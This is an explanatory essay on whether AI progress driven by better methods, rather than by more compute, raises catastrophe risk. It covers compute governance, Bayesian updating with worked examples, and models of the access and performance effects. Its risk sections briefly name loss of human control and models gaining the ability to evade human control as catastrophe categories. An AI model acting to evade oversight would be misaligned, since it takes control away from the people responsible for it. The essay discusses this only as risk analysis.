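# Algorithmic efficiency, compute scaling and the risk of AI catastrophe

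## Two ways AI gets better, and why the difference might matter for risk

An artificial intelligence (AI) model can become more capable because its developer trains it with more computing power, or because the developer finds better methods and data that get more out of the same computing power. Usually both happen at once, and outsiders struggle to tell how much each contributed. The distinction matters to people who study the risks of AI because more computing power requires scarce chips and large buildings, while a better method is information that others can copy. When AI improves faster than forecasters expected, the danger may depend partly on whether the unexpected progress came from more computing power or from better methods and data.

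### What goes into a model

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A developer trains the network by passing data through it and adjusting the parameters slightly after each batch to improve the outputs. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training a language model takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token of text (a word or part of a word), so a network with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens needs about $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

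In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does this on text that the developer held back:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Researchers often quote the exponential of the loss, $e^L$, called perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, the same as for a choice among ten equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes such a predictor as equivalent to a text compressor, and regards progress on better compressors as key to understanding progress in AI.

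Post-training follows pretraining and shapes how the model reasons and acts. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a reward. Writing for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of post-training, which is where models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) adds that developers' scores are hard to compare because they use different data and split text into tokens differently, though he still thinks the measure is highly useful.

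Running a trained model is called inference. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in a training run, but popular models answer a great many people. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) concluded that inference already took up most AI compute.

### Efficiency gains and effective compute

An efficiency gain is a reduction in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. The research organisation Epoch AI illustrates this with a graph that has training compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis. Models built with the same set of methods lie on a rising line. A better method moves the line to the left, so a developer can reach the same capability with less compute or a higher capability with the same compute. Better methods include careful filtering of the training text as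 well as new algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency improves several-fold a year, with very wide error bars, and suspects that most of the gain comes from better data.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measure a single improvement by its compute-equivalent gain. Suppose an enhancement raises the performance of a model with training compute $C$. They estimate the training compute $C'$ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the same performance, and the gain is $C'/C$.

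One example is Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters whose developers gave it extra training in using a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outperformed OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, even though GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. On those tests, the extra training therefore improved performance by as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training compute would have, while adding only roughly 0.1 per cent to the compute used. This estimate applies only to those tests, because a calculator helps with little besides arithmetic, whereas more pretraining tends to improve performance on all kinds of tasks.

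Effective compute combines the two sources of progress in one quantity:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{efficiency gain} \times \text{training compute}$$

A developer wants to train a model with ten times the effective compute of its last one. It can build a cluster that supplies ten times the training compute and keep its old methods, or keep its cluster and find methods that are ten times as efficient.

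| | Training compute | Efficiency gain | Effective compute | Compute needed to match the last model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| More compute, old methods | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Same compute, better methods | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |

The two new models are equally capable by the identity, but the last column differs. Buying a bigger cluster doesn't change how much compute everyone else needs to reproduce the previous model, whereas discovering a better method lets anyone who learns it do so with a tenth of the compute.

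Real improvements do not always multiply this neatly, because some are scale-dependent, meaning that the compute-equivalent gain varies with the size of the training run and usually grows with it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient over ten years, compared with a 32-fold gain from Moore's law (the long-running trend towards denser, cheaper chips). For small runs of $10^{16}$ FLOP, however, it finds that the algorithmic gain could be only about 20-fold. Scale-dependent improvements therefore help someone with a small budget much less than the 22,000-fold figure suggests.

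Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, produces an efficiency gain that is hard to equate with having more compute. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities for 3 per cent of the teacher's compute budget. For a developer catching up, that is a thirtyfold efficiency gain. But distillation requires a stronger model to exist already, so a developer at the frontier cannot use it to advance by the same factor.

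### Cheaper chips and cheaper answers

The cost of training also falls when chips improve, and this is a different matter from algorithmic efficiency. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write the performance $p$ that an investment of $i$ dollars can buy as

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

where $f_h$ turns dollars into operations and $f_a$ turns operations into performance. They give the example of an image classifier that reaches 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard picture-recognition test. Training one cost over 1,000 dollars in 2017 and 5 dollars in 2021, a fall to which both functions contributed.

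Better chips improve $f_h$, which makes a run cheaper without changing the number of operations it takes, while better methods improve $f_a$, which reduces the number of operations. Both can spread a capability to people who could not previously afford it. But a rule based on FLOP will still cover a run on cheaper chips, and it may miss a run that needs fewer operations because of better methods.

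Training efficiency is also distinct from inference efficiency, which determines how much compute a finished model needs to run. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* notes that better algorithms can let developers run more copies of an AI system, faster copies or more intelligent ones. A capability graph shows only the gain in intelligence.

The boundary between training and inference is not strict, because a developer can sometimes use inference compute in place of training compute, for instance by letting a model work longer on each problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes this as a way to reach frontier capability with no additional training compute. It also predicts that efficiency gains will make inference harder to oversee, since capable inference will need less and less compute. *Small models, big threats* (2026) describes the same trend on consumer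 devices, where compact models increasingly do what once took large systems. Inference efficiency has more to do with who can use an existing dangerous model than with who can make one, which depends on training efficiency.

### Why compute is easier to govern than methods

Sastry and colleagues make the standard case for compute as a way for governments to regulate AI. Their first point is that big clusters are hard to hide. An AI supercomputer holds tens of thousands of specialised chips, and 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. A chip's owner can stop others from using it, and two users cannot have the same processing time. Chips are also easy to count, and their speed is easy to measure.

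The supply chain for advanced AI chips is also concentrated. According to Sastry and colleagues, in early 2024 TSMC alone manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML made. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing such chips for data centres. A government that wants to know who could train a frontier model, or to stop someone from training one, can therefore start with a few firms.

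Higher spending has contributed more than cheaper hardware to the growth of compute. By the same authors' figures, the training compute of notable AI systems doubled about every six months after 2010, while the number of operations a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by spending more on bigger clusters, which few organisations can afford.

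A method has almost none of these properties. Once a developer publishes it, others can copy it at almost no cost, and the copies remain even if the developer withdraws the original paper. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, in the 1970s. Secrecy helps for a time, and they expected frontier developers (the few organisations that train the most capable models) to become more guarded about their algorithms. But thieves can steal a secret method, and rival researchers can rediscover it.

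The contrast between compute and methods is a matter of degree. Builders can put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite photograph of one does not show what its chips are computing. Researchers usually need compute to discover new methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) accordingly models experimental compute separately from training compute and from the multiplier that turns training compute into effective compute. A developer with a lot of compute may therefore find a method first and be the only one to have it for a while.

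### The argument

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the steady decline in compute requirements the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) warns that this decline may eventually let actors obtain dangerously capable systems despite restrictions on hardware.

*The Closing Window* (2026) explains how. Suppose governments monitor large clusters and set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Once developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute than the threshold, governments have to lower it. If the compute needed keeps falling, dangerous training runs will fit on small clusters that nobody monitors. At the extreme, a single consumer graphics chip would be enough, and governing AI through compute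 would probably become infeasible.

Applied to surprises, the reasoning goes as follows.

1. An efficiency gain lowers the compute needed for a given capability, so it spreads that capability to more actors.
2. The same gain weakens compute-based oversight, because dangerous training runs become smaller and harder to detect.
3. Progress that comes from more compute stays concentrated in a few developers and visible to governments.
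4. Therefore, if AI turns out more capable than expected, estimates of catastrophe risk should rise more when the cause is efficiency than when it is compute.

The conclusion rests on the unstated premise that wide, unobserved access to a capability is more dangerous than concentrated access. How plausible this is depends on the kind of catastrophe. "AI catastrophe" covers mass-casualty misuse, such as an attack with a pathogen that AI helped to design; loss of human control over AI systems; and a small group seizing power with AI's help.

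The argument is strongest for misuse. Epoch AI describes a scenario where language models become good enough to help novices make biological weapons, and novices soon have enough compute to train such models themselves. That follows only if the methods are easy to replicate. The argument is less clear for loss of control. Having more developers raises the chance that one is careless, but Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities, including the ability to evade human control, to appear first in the models of the largest investors in compute. Efficiency gains make those models more capable too, which they call the performance effect, as opposed to the access effect that premise 1 describes.

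For the risk of a seizure of power, the argument may even support the opposite conclusion. Concentration, which premise 3 counts as a safeguard, is what would make a takeover possible, and Sastry and colleagues themselves warn that centralised power can have catastrophic downsides.

The comparison also holds the size of the surprise fixed. Suppose forecasters expected effective compute to grow tenfold over some period, and it grew a hundredfold. In one case the extra factor of ten came from larger clusters and in the other from better methods, but the best models are equally capable in both. This excludes the simpler worry that efficiency is dangerous because it makes AI improve quickly, since extra compute would have made it improve just as quickly.

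When AI progress does surprise people, the cause is seldom obvious. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, report that the logarithm of perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. They use figures that OpenAI published in November 2026. Their graph plots loss against each model's release date, so it cannot by itself show whether the faster fall came from larger training runs or better methods.

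## What probability theory says about learning the source of a surprise

A forecaster who sees AI improving faster than expected may not know for months whether bigger clusters or better methods were responsible. Until she does, her risk estimate has to allow for both explanations, which limits how much it can change once she learns the source.

### Bayes' rule and expected evidence

Bayesian philosophers and statisticians treat a person's degrees of belief as probabilities. They call the estimate that someone holds before a piece of news the prior, and the estimate afterwards the posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two. It is simplest when written with odds, meaning the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

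$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}$$

Here $H$ is the hypothesis, $\neg H$ its negation and $E$ the evidence. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) uses the example of a randomly chosen American who was alive on 1 January 2000. The chance that this person died during the year was 0.87 per cent. Those who died were about ten times as likely to be 75 or older as those who survived, so learning that the person was at least 75 raises that chance to 8.2 per cent.

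Bayes' rule also constrains what people can expect to believe later. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, derives the constraint in three lines. If a hypothesis is true, it is true either together with the evidence or without it, so $P(H) = P(H,E) + P(H,\neg E)$. Rewriting both terms as conditional probabilities gives

$$P(H) = P(H\mid E)\,P(E) + P(H\mid \neg E)\,P(\neg E)$$

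The right-hand side is the average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each piece of news is. The prior therefore has to equal the expected posterior.

The direction of an update can still be predictable. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) works through a case equivalent to tossing a coin that is either fair or has an unknown bias. The two possibilities start out equally likely. After five heads in a row, the probability of the unknown bias is 84 per cent. There is an 80 per cent chance of a sixth head, which would raise it to 90 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance of a tail, which would lower it to 60 per cent. The average of these two results, weighted by their chances, is still 84 per cent.

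Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, applies this to people who become more worried each time a better model appears. He argues that if they can foresee what will worry them, they should worry now. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, will be "scary smart". They would put the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at 50 per cent if it is, and at 10 per cent if it isn't. Their estimate today has to be 42 per cent, because $0.8 \times 50 + 0.2 \times 10 = 42$.

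Carlsmith thinks he got this wrong himself. In 2021 he put the risk by 2070 at 5 per cent and the chance that developers would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65 per cent. Those figures implied a risk of only about 8 per cent if such systems were built, and on reflection he expected to be more frightened than an 8 per cent risk would warrant when he faced them.

The same constraint limits large increases. Suppose the prior is $p$, and there is a probability $k$ that the posterior will be at least $x$ times as high. Those cases alone contribute at least $kxp$ to the average posterior, which must equal $p$, so $k$ cannot exceed $1/x$. As Carlsmith puts it, nobody should think it more than 50 per cent likely that their estimate will double. For example, someone might put catastrophe risk at 2 per cent but expect to raise it to 20 per cent if they learned of an efficiency surprise.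 If they give such a surprise a one-in-five chance, that possibility alone contributes 4 percentage points to the average, so their 2 per cent estimate was already too low.

All this assumes that people expect to respond sensibly to what they learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone eating spaghetti who knows that in a year she will have forgotten what she ate. Her future uncertainty gives her no reason to doubt that she is eating spaghetti now. Carlsmith notes that people who fear flying know they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimates in advance.

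### A worked example

The following numbers are purely illustrative. AI has progressed faster than expected, and a forecaster thinks that efficiency and compute are equally likely to be the source of the surprise. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 14 per cent if the source is efficiency and 11 per cent if it is compute. Until she learns which it was, her estimate has to be

$$0.5 \times 14\% + 0.5 \times 11\% = 12.5\%$$

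Her estimate rises by 1.5 points if she learns that the source was efficiency, and falls by the same amount if she learns that it was compute. She can't stay at 11 per cent just because nobody has yet shown that efficiency was responsible. That figure would be consistent with her other opinions only if she were certain that the source was compute.

Her 12.5 per cent is equivalent to odds of 1 to 7. On her figures, efficiency is the source in 56 per cent of the cases that end in catastrophe and 49 per cent of those that don't, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.14. This is much weaker evidence than in the mortality example, where the ratio is ten.

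To generalise, let $q$ be the probability that the source is efficiency, and let $r_E$ and $r_C$ be the risks given efficiency and compute. Then

$$\text{change on learning efficiency} = (1-q)(r_E - r_C)$$

$$\text{change on learning compute} = -q\,(r_E - r_C)$$

The more strongly someone expected efficiency to be the source, the less their risk estimate changes when this is confirmed. With $q$ at 80 per cent, the forecaster's initial risk estimate would be 13.4 per cent. It would rise by 0.6 percentage points if the source proved to be efficiency and fall by 2.4 if it proved to be compute. The direction of the change depends only on whether $r_E$ is greater than $r_C$. Claiming that an efficiency surprise should raise risk estimates more than an equal compute surprise means claiming that $r_E$ is greater.

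Forecasters can state such conditional estimates explicitly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked eight superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, conditional on the answers to various nearer-term questions. It used their forecasts to measure how much they would learn when each question resolved. Questions from structured expert interviews that would resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. Researchers could apply the same procedure to a question about the source of a surprise. On the illustrative figures, that question would have modest value, since either answer moves the estimate by only 1.5 points.

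### Where the gap comes from

The forecaster can split each total by kind of catastrophe, counting only whichever comes first so that the categories don't overlap.

| Source of the surprise | Misuse | Loss of control | Seizure of power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 4% | 8% | 2% | 14% |
| Compute | 2% | 7% | 2% | 11% |

Misuse accounts for two points of the three-point difference between the totals. She thinks cheaper training doubles the risk of misuse because it gives many more people access to dangerous capabilities. She adds a point for loss of control because there are more developers who might be careless, and sees no difference for seizures of power.

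A second forecaster agrees that efficiency doubles the risk of misuse and adds a percentage point to the risk of losing control. But he expects safeguards to stop most misuse, and he is much more worried that a developer with an enormous cluster could use its lead to take power.

| Source of the surprise | Misuse | Loss of control | Seizure of power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 2% | 8% | 1% | 11% |
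| Compute | 1% | 7% | 6% | 14% |

Before they learn the source of the surprise, both forecasters put the probability of catastrophe at 12.5 per cent. If they learn that the source was efficiency, the first raises the estimate to 14 per cent and the second lowers it to 11, and both have followed Bayes' rule. For the estimate to fall, the second forecaster has to believe that concentrated compute makes at least one kind of catastrophe more likely. Giving less weight to misuse would not be enough on its own, because efficiency is at least as dangerous as compute in every column of the first table.

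Philosophers call the general difficulty the problem of the priors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with someone who has observed a hundred ravens, all of them black. The probabilities they started with determine whether this should make them more confident that the next raven will be black, and some coherent starting points lead to the opposite conclusion. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians add requirements, such as spreading belief evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason not to. Spreading belief evenly might justify the equal chances for efficiency and compute, but finding out which table is closer to the truth requires evidence about who gains access when training becomes cheaper, and about what people or AI systems can do with that access.

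The forecaster may also revise her table without any news, by thinking harder. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. He rightly became more confident in the theory although he had made no new observation, and philosophers still disagree about how to fit this into the Bayesian account. Someone who reads the argument about wider access for the first time may be in a similar position. Suppose the first forecaster finds it persuasive and raises her figure for misuse under efficiency from 4 to 6 per cent. Her overall estimate should then rise from 12.5 to 13.5 per cent before she knows anything about the source of the surprise.

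### Growth that forecasters already expected

Methods and data improve every year, so news of another improvement may not be surprising. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of how quickly language-model algorithms become more efficient. All three are roughly three- or fourfold a year, although they don't all measure training compute. If a forecaster expected a threefold gain and the actual gain was sixfold, she should respond only to the unexpected factor of two, because her estimate already included the other factor of three.

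People can also easily confuse the source of progress with the source of a surprise. Suppose forecasters expected effective compute to grow tenfold, with a fourfold efficiency gain and 2.5 times as much training compute, but it grew a hundredfold, with the expected fourfold efficiency gain and 25 times as much training compute. Developers could truthfully announce that their methods had become four times as efficient, but the whole surprise would have come from training compute.

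Growth in line with a forecast can still justify a small increase in estimated risk, because the forecaster wasn't certain it would happen. Carlsmith gives an example, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace, of someone in a boat who thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is a waterfall, it has a 10 per cent chance of being big enough to kill them. If there isn't, a sign after one mile will say so. Their risk of death is 8 per cent at first and 10 per cent once they have gone a mile without seeing the sign, even though they expected not to see it. Another year of threefold efficiency gains similarly justifies a small increase because it rules out the possibility that progress had stalled. A forecaster who treats the whole gain as a shock counts most of it twice.

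### Counting the same news twice

A forecaster who learns of an efficiency surprise learns both that AI is more capable than she expected and why. The reason explains the capability, so the two are not independent warnings.

Suppose the first forecaster initially gave fast progress a 20 per cent chance. She put the risk of catastrophe at 12.5 per cent if progress was fast and 7.5 per cent otherwise, so her overall estimate was 8.5 per cent. Seeing fast progress multiplies her odds of catastrophe by about 1.54, raising her estimate to 12.5 per cent. Learning that the source was efficiency multiplies them by a further 1.14, raising her estimate to 14 per cent. The second factor is small because it compares two cases of fast progress, one from efficiency and one from compute.

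An efficiency surprise multiplies the odds of catastrophe by about 1.75, compared with the odds before any surprise. That factor is the product of the 1.54 for fast progress and a smaller factor for learning that efficiency was the source. Someone who has already multiplied the odds by 1.54 and then multiplies them by 1.75 mistakenly counts the fast progress twice, and ends up with a probability of 20 per cent instead of 14.

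Someone can double count in the same way without doing any arithmetic, by arguing that an efficiency surprise is bad because it makes the leading developers' models more dangerous. An equal compute surprise would also make them more dangerous, so only the differences between the two cases, such as who else can train a comparable model and whether governments would notice, can justify raising the probability from 12.5 to 14 per cent.

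### Treating a likely source as a known one

Outsiders rarely find out for certain where a speed-up came from, and analysts still disagree about the source of the 2026 speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, and reported that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, seemed to be driving it. Developers build these models with new post-training methods, but they also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning and inference. Knowing that reasoning models were responsible therefore doesn't settle how much of the speed-up came from efficiency.

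Suppose the forecaster finds a clue, such as the absence of any new data centre large enough to explain the surprise. She judges that this would be seven-thirds as probable if the source was efficiency as if it was compute. Her odds on efficiency go from 1 to 1 to 7 to 3, which is a probability of 70 per cent. Her risk estimate should now be

$$0.7 \times 14\% + 0.3 \times 11\% = 13.1\%$$

This is an increase of 0.6 points. A forecaster who treated efficiency as the established source would immediately raise her estimate to 14 per cent. She would then have a 30 per cent chance of having to lower it to 11 and no chance of having to raise it, so she should expect to lower it by 0.9 points on average. This violates the requirement that her present estimate equal her expected future estimate.

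The calculation uses Jeffrey conditionalization, a form of Bayesian updating for evidence that makes something more likely without making it certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with a gambler who believes that a horse called Mudrunner does well on muddy courses. Dark clouds make her more confident that the course will be muddy, and therefore that the horse will win, but they don't change her opinion of how well it runs in mud. In the AI case, the forecaster changes the probability of each source and keeps the 14 and 11 per cent fixed.

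Being 70 per cent sure that efficiency was the source is different from being certain that it supplied 70 per cent of the unexpected growth. If effective compute reached ten times the expected level, a 70 per cent share on a logarithmic scale means that efficiency contributed an extra factor of about 5 and compute an extra factor of about 2. The risk from that mixture need not be 13.1 per cent, because an extra factor of 5 might be enough to bring a dangerous training run within reach of many new actors, or it might fall just short.

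Keeping the 14 and 11 per cent fixed is also correct only if the evidence bears on risk solely through what it reveals about the source, which is often not the case. Suppose the forecaster's 14 per cent for efficiency is an average of 16 per cent if the developer publishes its method and 12 per cent if it keeps the method secret, and she considers the two equally likely. If she becomes 70 per cent confident that a published method was responsible, and otherwise suspects compute, her estimate should be 14.5 per cent. If she is instead 70 per cent confident that a secret method was responsible, it should be 11.7 per cent. This is lower than her original 12.5 per cent, even though she now thinks efficiency is the more likely source.

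## Models of who gains when training becomes cheaper

Both illustrative forecasters assumed that an efficiency surprise doubles the risk of misuse, because cheaper training gives more people access to dangerous capabilities. Simple economic models help to check that assumption by showing who gains from a better method, how much, and how long they would otherwise have waited.

### The access and performance effects

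Pilz and colleagues model performance as $p = f_a(f_h(i))$. An investment of $i$ dollars buys a compute budget $b = f_h(i)$, and the developer's methods turn that budget into performance $p = f_a(b)$. Performance here is something researchers can measure directly, such as loss. A capability, such as solving coding problems, may appear abruptly as performance gradually improves.

Suppose that methods improve between year $t$ and year $t+1$, so that every compute budget yields more than it did before:

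$$f_a^{t+1}(b) > f_a^{t}(b)$$

With the new methods, a developer that keeps the same budget $b$ gets a better model, which is the performance effect. Since performance rises smoothly with compute, some smaller budget $b'$ must now yield exactly the performance that $b$ used to. Anyone who can afford $b'$ but not $b$ has gained access to that performance, which is the access effect.

Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, had already derived both effects for training data. They represent an improvement as a function $g$ that makes a dataset of size $d$ as useful as one of size $g(d) > d$, so performance rises from $f(d)$ to $f(g(d))$. An improvement can act like a fixed amount of extra data, $g(d) = d + c$, as when a model first learns from another dataset. It can also multiply the value of each example, $g(d) = ad$, as when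 researchers choose more informative examples. A fixed addition helps a developer with little data far more than one with a lot, while multiplication leaves the ratio between their effective dataset sizes unchanged. The usual definition of effective compute assumes multiplication.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget. As methods improve, the large investor reaches a new capability first, followed by the company and eventually the individual. By then the large investor has a much better model.

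### A leader and a small actor

Suppose a leading developer can afford a training run of $10^{27}$ FLOP and a small actor can afford $10^{24}$. The table compares a 100-fold increase in the leader's compute with a 100-fold efficiency gain that both can use.

| | Leader's effective compute | Small actor's effective compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surprise | $10^{27}$ | $10^{24}$ | 1,000 |
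| 100-fold efficiency gain, shared | $10^{29}$ | $10^{26}$ | 1,000 |
| 100-fold more compute, leader only | $10^{29}$ | $10^{24}$ | 100,000 |

The leader's model is equally capable in both cases, but the small actor's model improves only if the source is efficiency.

The small actor gains the capabilities that need between $10^{24}$ and $10^{26}$ FLOP with the old methods, all of which the leader could already reach with its $10^{27}$. The capabilities that are new to the world need between $10^{27}$ and $10^{29}$, and the leader acquires those in both cases. However, a developer just behind the frontier, with $10^{26}$ FLOP, would go to an effective $10^{28}$ and could train a better model than any that existed before the surprise. How much an efficiency surprise adds to the risk therefore depends on how many actors have each level of compute, and on whether any dangerous capability lies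 in the range they have just gained.

The small actor would have reached $10^{26}$ eventually anyway, because methods improve every year. If efficiency grows by a factor of $g$ a year, the wait for a total gain of $G$ is

$$t = \frac{\ln G}{\ln g}$$

A 100-fold gain would take 4.2 years if efficiency were growing 3-fold a year, and 2 years if it were growing 10-fold. *The Closing Window* cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and at 60-fold the gain would take about 13 months. The faster efficiency was already growing, the less a surprise gain of a given size changes the date.

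The same formula gives the leader's head start at the new frontier. Suppose that efficiency grows threefold a year, not counting the surprise, that everyone shares the gains, and that neither actor otherwise buys more compute.

| | Leader reaches $10^{29}$ | Small actor reaches $10^{29}$ | Leader's head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| No surprise | in 4.2 years | in 10.5 years | 6.3 years |
| Efficiency surprise | now | in 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
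| Compute surprise | now | in 10.5 years | 10.5 years |

An efficiency surprise brings forward both the leader's date and the date of widespread access by 4.2 years, so the leader's head start doesn't change. An equal compute surprise brings forward only the leader's date, so the head start grows. On these assumptions, the world has less time to prepare for widespread access after an efficiency surprise than after a compute surprise.

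### Secret methods and leaked models

The small actor gains nothing from a method the leader keeps secret. An efficiency surprise then gives the leader $10^{29}$ and leaves the small actor at $10^{24}$, just as a compute surprise would. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. They expect secret methods to spread mainly when employees change companies, someone leaks them, or other researchers make the same discovery.

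Only some efficiency gains spread between developers. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the shared gains from the rest using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release date and developer. Progress common to the whole field multiplied effective compute by 7.5 over the period, but the most efficient developers also got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as small developers did. If a 100-fold gain consisted of a shared factor of 7.5 and a remainder that the leader kept secret, the small actor would have an effective compute of $7.5 \times 10^{24}$, less than a tenth of what it would have if the leader shared everything.

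Mertens and colleagues also found that efficiency mattered most below the frontier. Among the best models, compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance. But the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score of 15 per cent fell 50-fold, with shared and proprietary methods contributing about equally. The compute figures for the large proprietary models are rough outside estimates, but compute remained the main driver of frontier progress when the researchers left those models out. The data also exclude reasoning models, so they offer little evidence about the methods behind the most recent progress.

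Even a published method may not help everyone equally, because some improvements depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* raises the possibility that some algorithms make small models worse while improving large ones. A method might multiply effective compute by 100 at $10^{27}$ FLOP but by only 5 at $10^{24}$. The leader would again reach $10^{29}$, but the small actor would have only $5 \times 10^{24}$.

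Leaked or published models have the opposite effect, because they let the small actor skip training. If the leader releases the parameters of its best model, or a thief steals them, the small actor gets a $10^{29}$ model whether the leader built it with better methods or more compute. Pilz and colleagues give Meta's release of Llama 2 in July 2023 as an example of a large developer letting others avoid the cost of training, and stress that nobody can reverse such a release.

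Whether capability comes from more training compute or better methods would still affect how much compute a leaked model needs to run. A developer that uses 100 times as much training compute by increasing parameters and training tokens tenfold each gets a model that needs about ten times as much compute per answer. Better methods might achieve the same capability without a larger network, so the resulting model could be easier for a thief to use.

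The comparison also assumes that the leader doesn't react to cheaper training by buying more compute. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* gives an economic reason to expect that it will. If AI can readily replace other things that companies pay for, they will spend a larger share of their money on it as it becomes cheaper. If AI mainly complements those things, its share will fall. If the leader responded to the 100-fold gain by buying ten times as much compute, it would reach $10^{30}$ and widen its advantage over the small actor from 1,000 to 10,000. An efficiency surprise can therefore cause a compute surprise, and a forecaster who sees both may find it hard to tell how much risk comes from each.

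### Performance ceilings

A leader with 1,000 times as much effective compute does not have a model that is 1,000 times as useful. Performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s and have had little room to improve since. Once the leader is near the ceiling on a task, further efficiency gains barely improve its performance there but still help everyone behind it catch up.

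Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that something similar applies to language models in general. They use a published formula for the loss that a developer can reach with effective compute $C$:

$$L(C) = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

In the formula, loss never falls below 1.7 however much compute a developer uses, and each further tenfold increase in compute reduces it by less than the one before. The leader's loss is initially about 0.13 lower than the small actor's. The shared efficiency gain halves this difference to 0.07, although the leader still has 1,000 times as much effective compute. The compute surprise instead increases the difference by about a quarter from its initial value, to 0.17.

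Gundlach and colleagues work out how such a gap develops over time. They imagine a developer with a fixed budget of 1,000 dollars and a leader that starts with the same amount but spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Hardware gives both 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year, and better algorithms multiply effective compute by 2.8. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows about fourfold a year and the leader's about fourteenfold. If $C_0$ is the compute that both start with, the gap after $t$ years is

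$$\Delta L = 1070\left[(3.9^t C_0)^{-0.155} - (14^t C_0)^{-0.155}\right]$$

The gap between the leader and the small developer starts at zero, peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, because the leader's loss approaches the floor while the small developer's loss still has a long way to fall. With an older estimate of how quickly loss falls with compute, the peak comes after about ten years. Gundlach and colleagues call the time when the leader is far ahead a possible "governance window", in which regulators can concentrate on a few large developers and those developers can learn to make their models safe. They add that a small group could use the same period to accumulate power.

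They also list reasons why the gap might not close. The floor exists because the model is learning to predict a fixed body of human text, but reinforcement learning and machine-generated training data may teach models things that no human text contains. Small differences in loss can also correspond to large differences in ability, because a skill such as arithmetic affects only a few tokens in a body of text. In a contest between two AI systems, a slight advantage may be enough to win most of the time.

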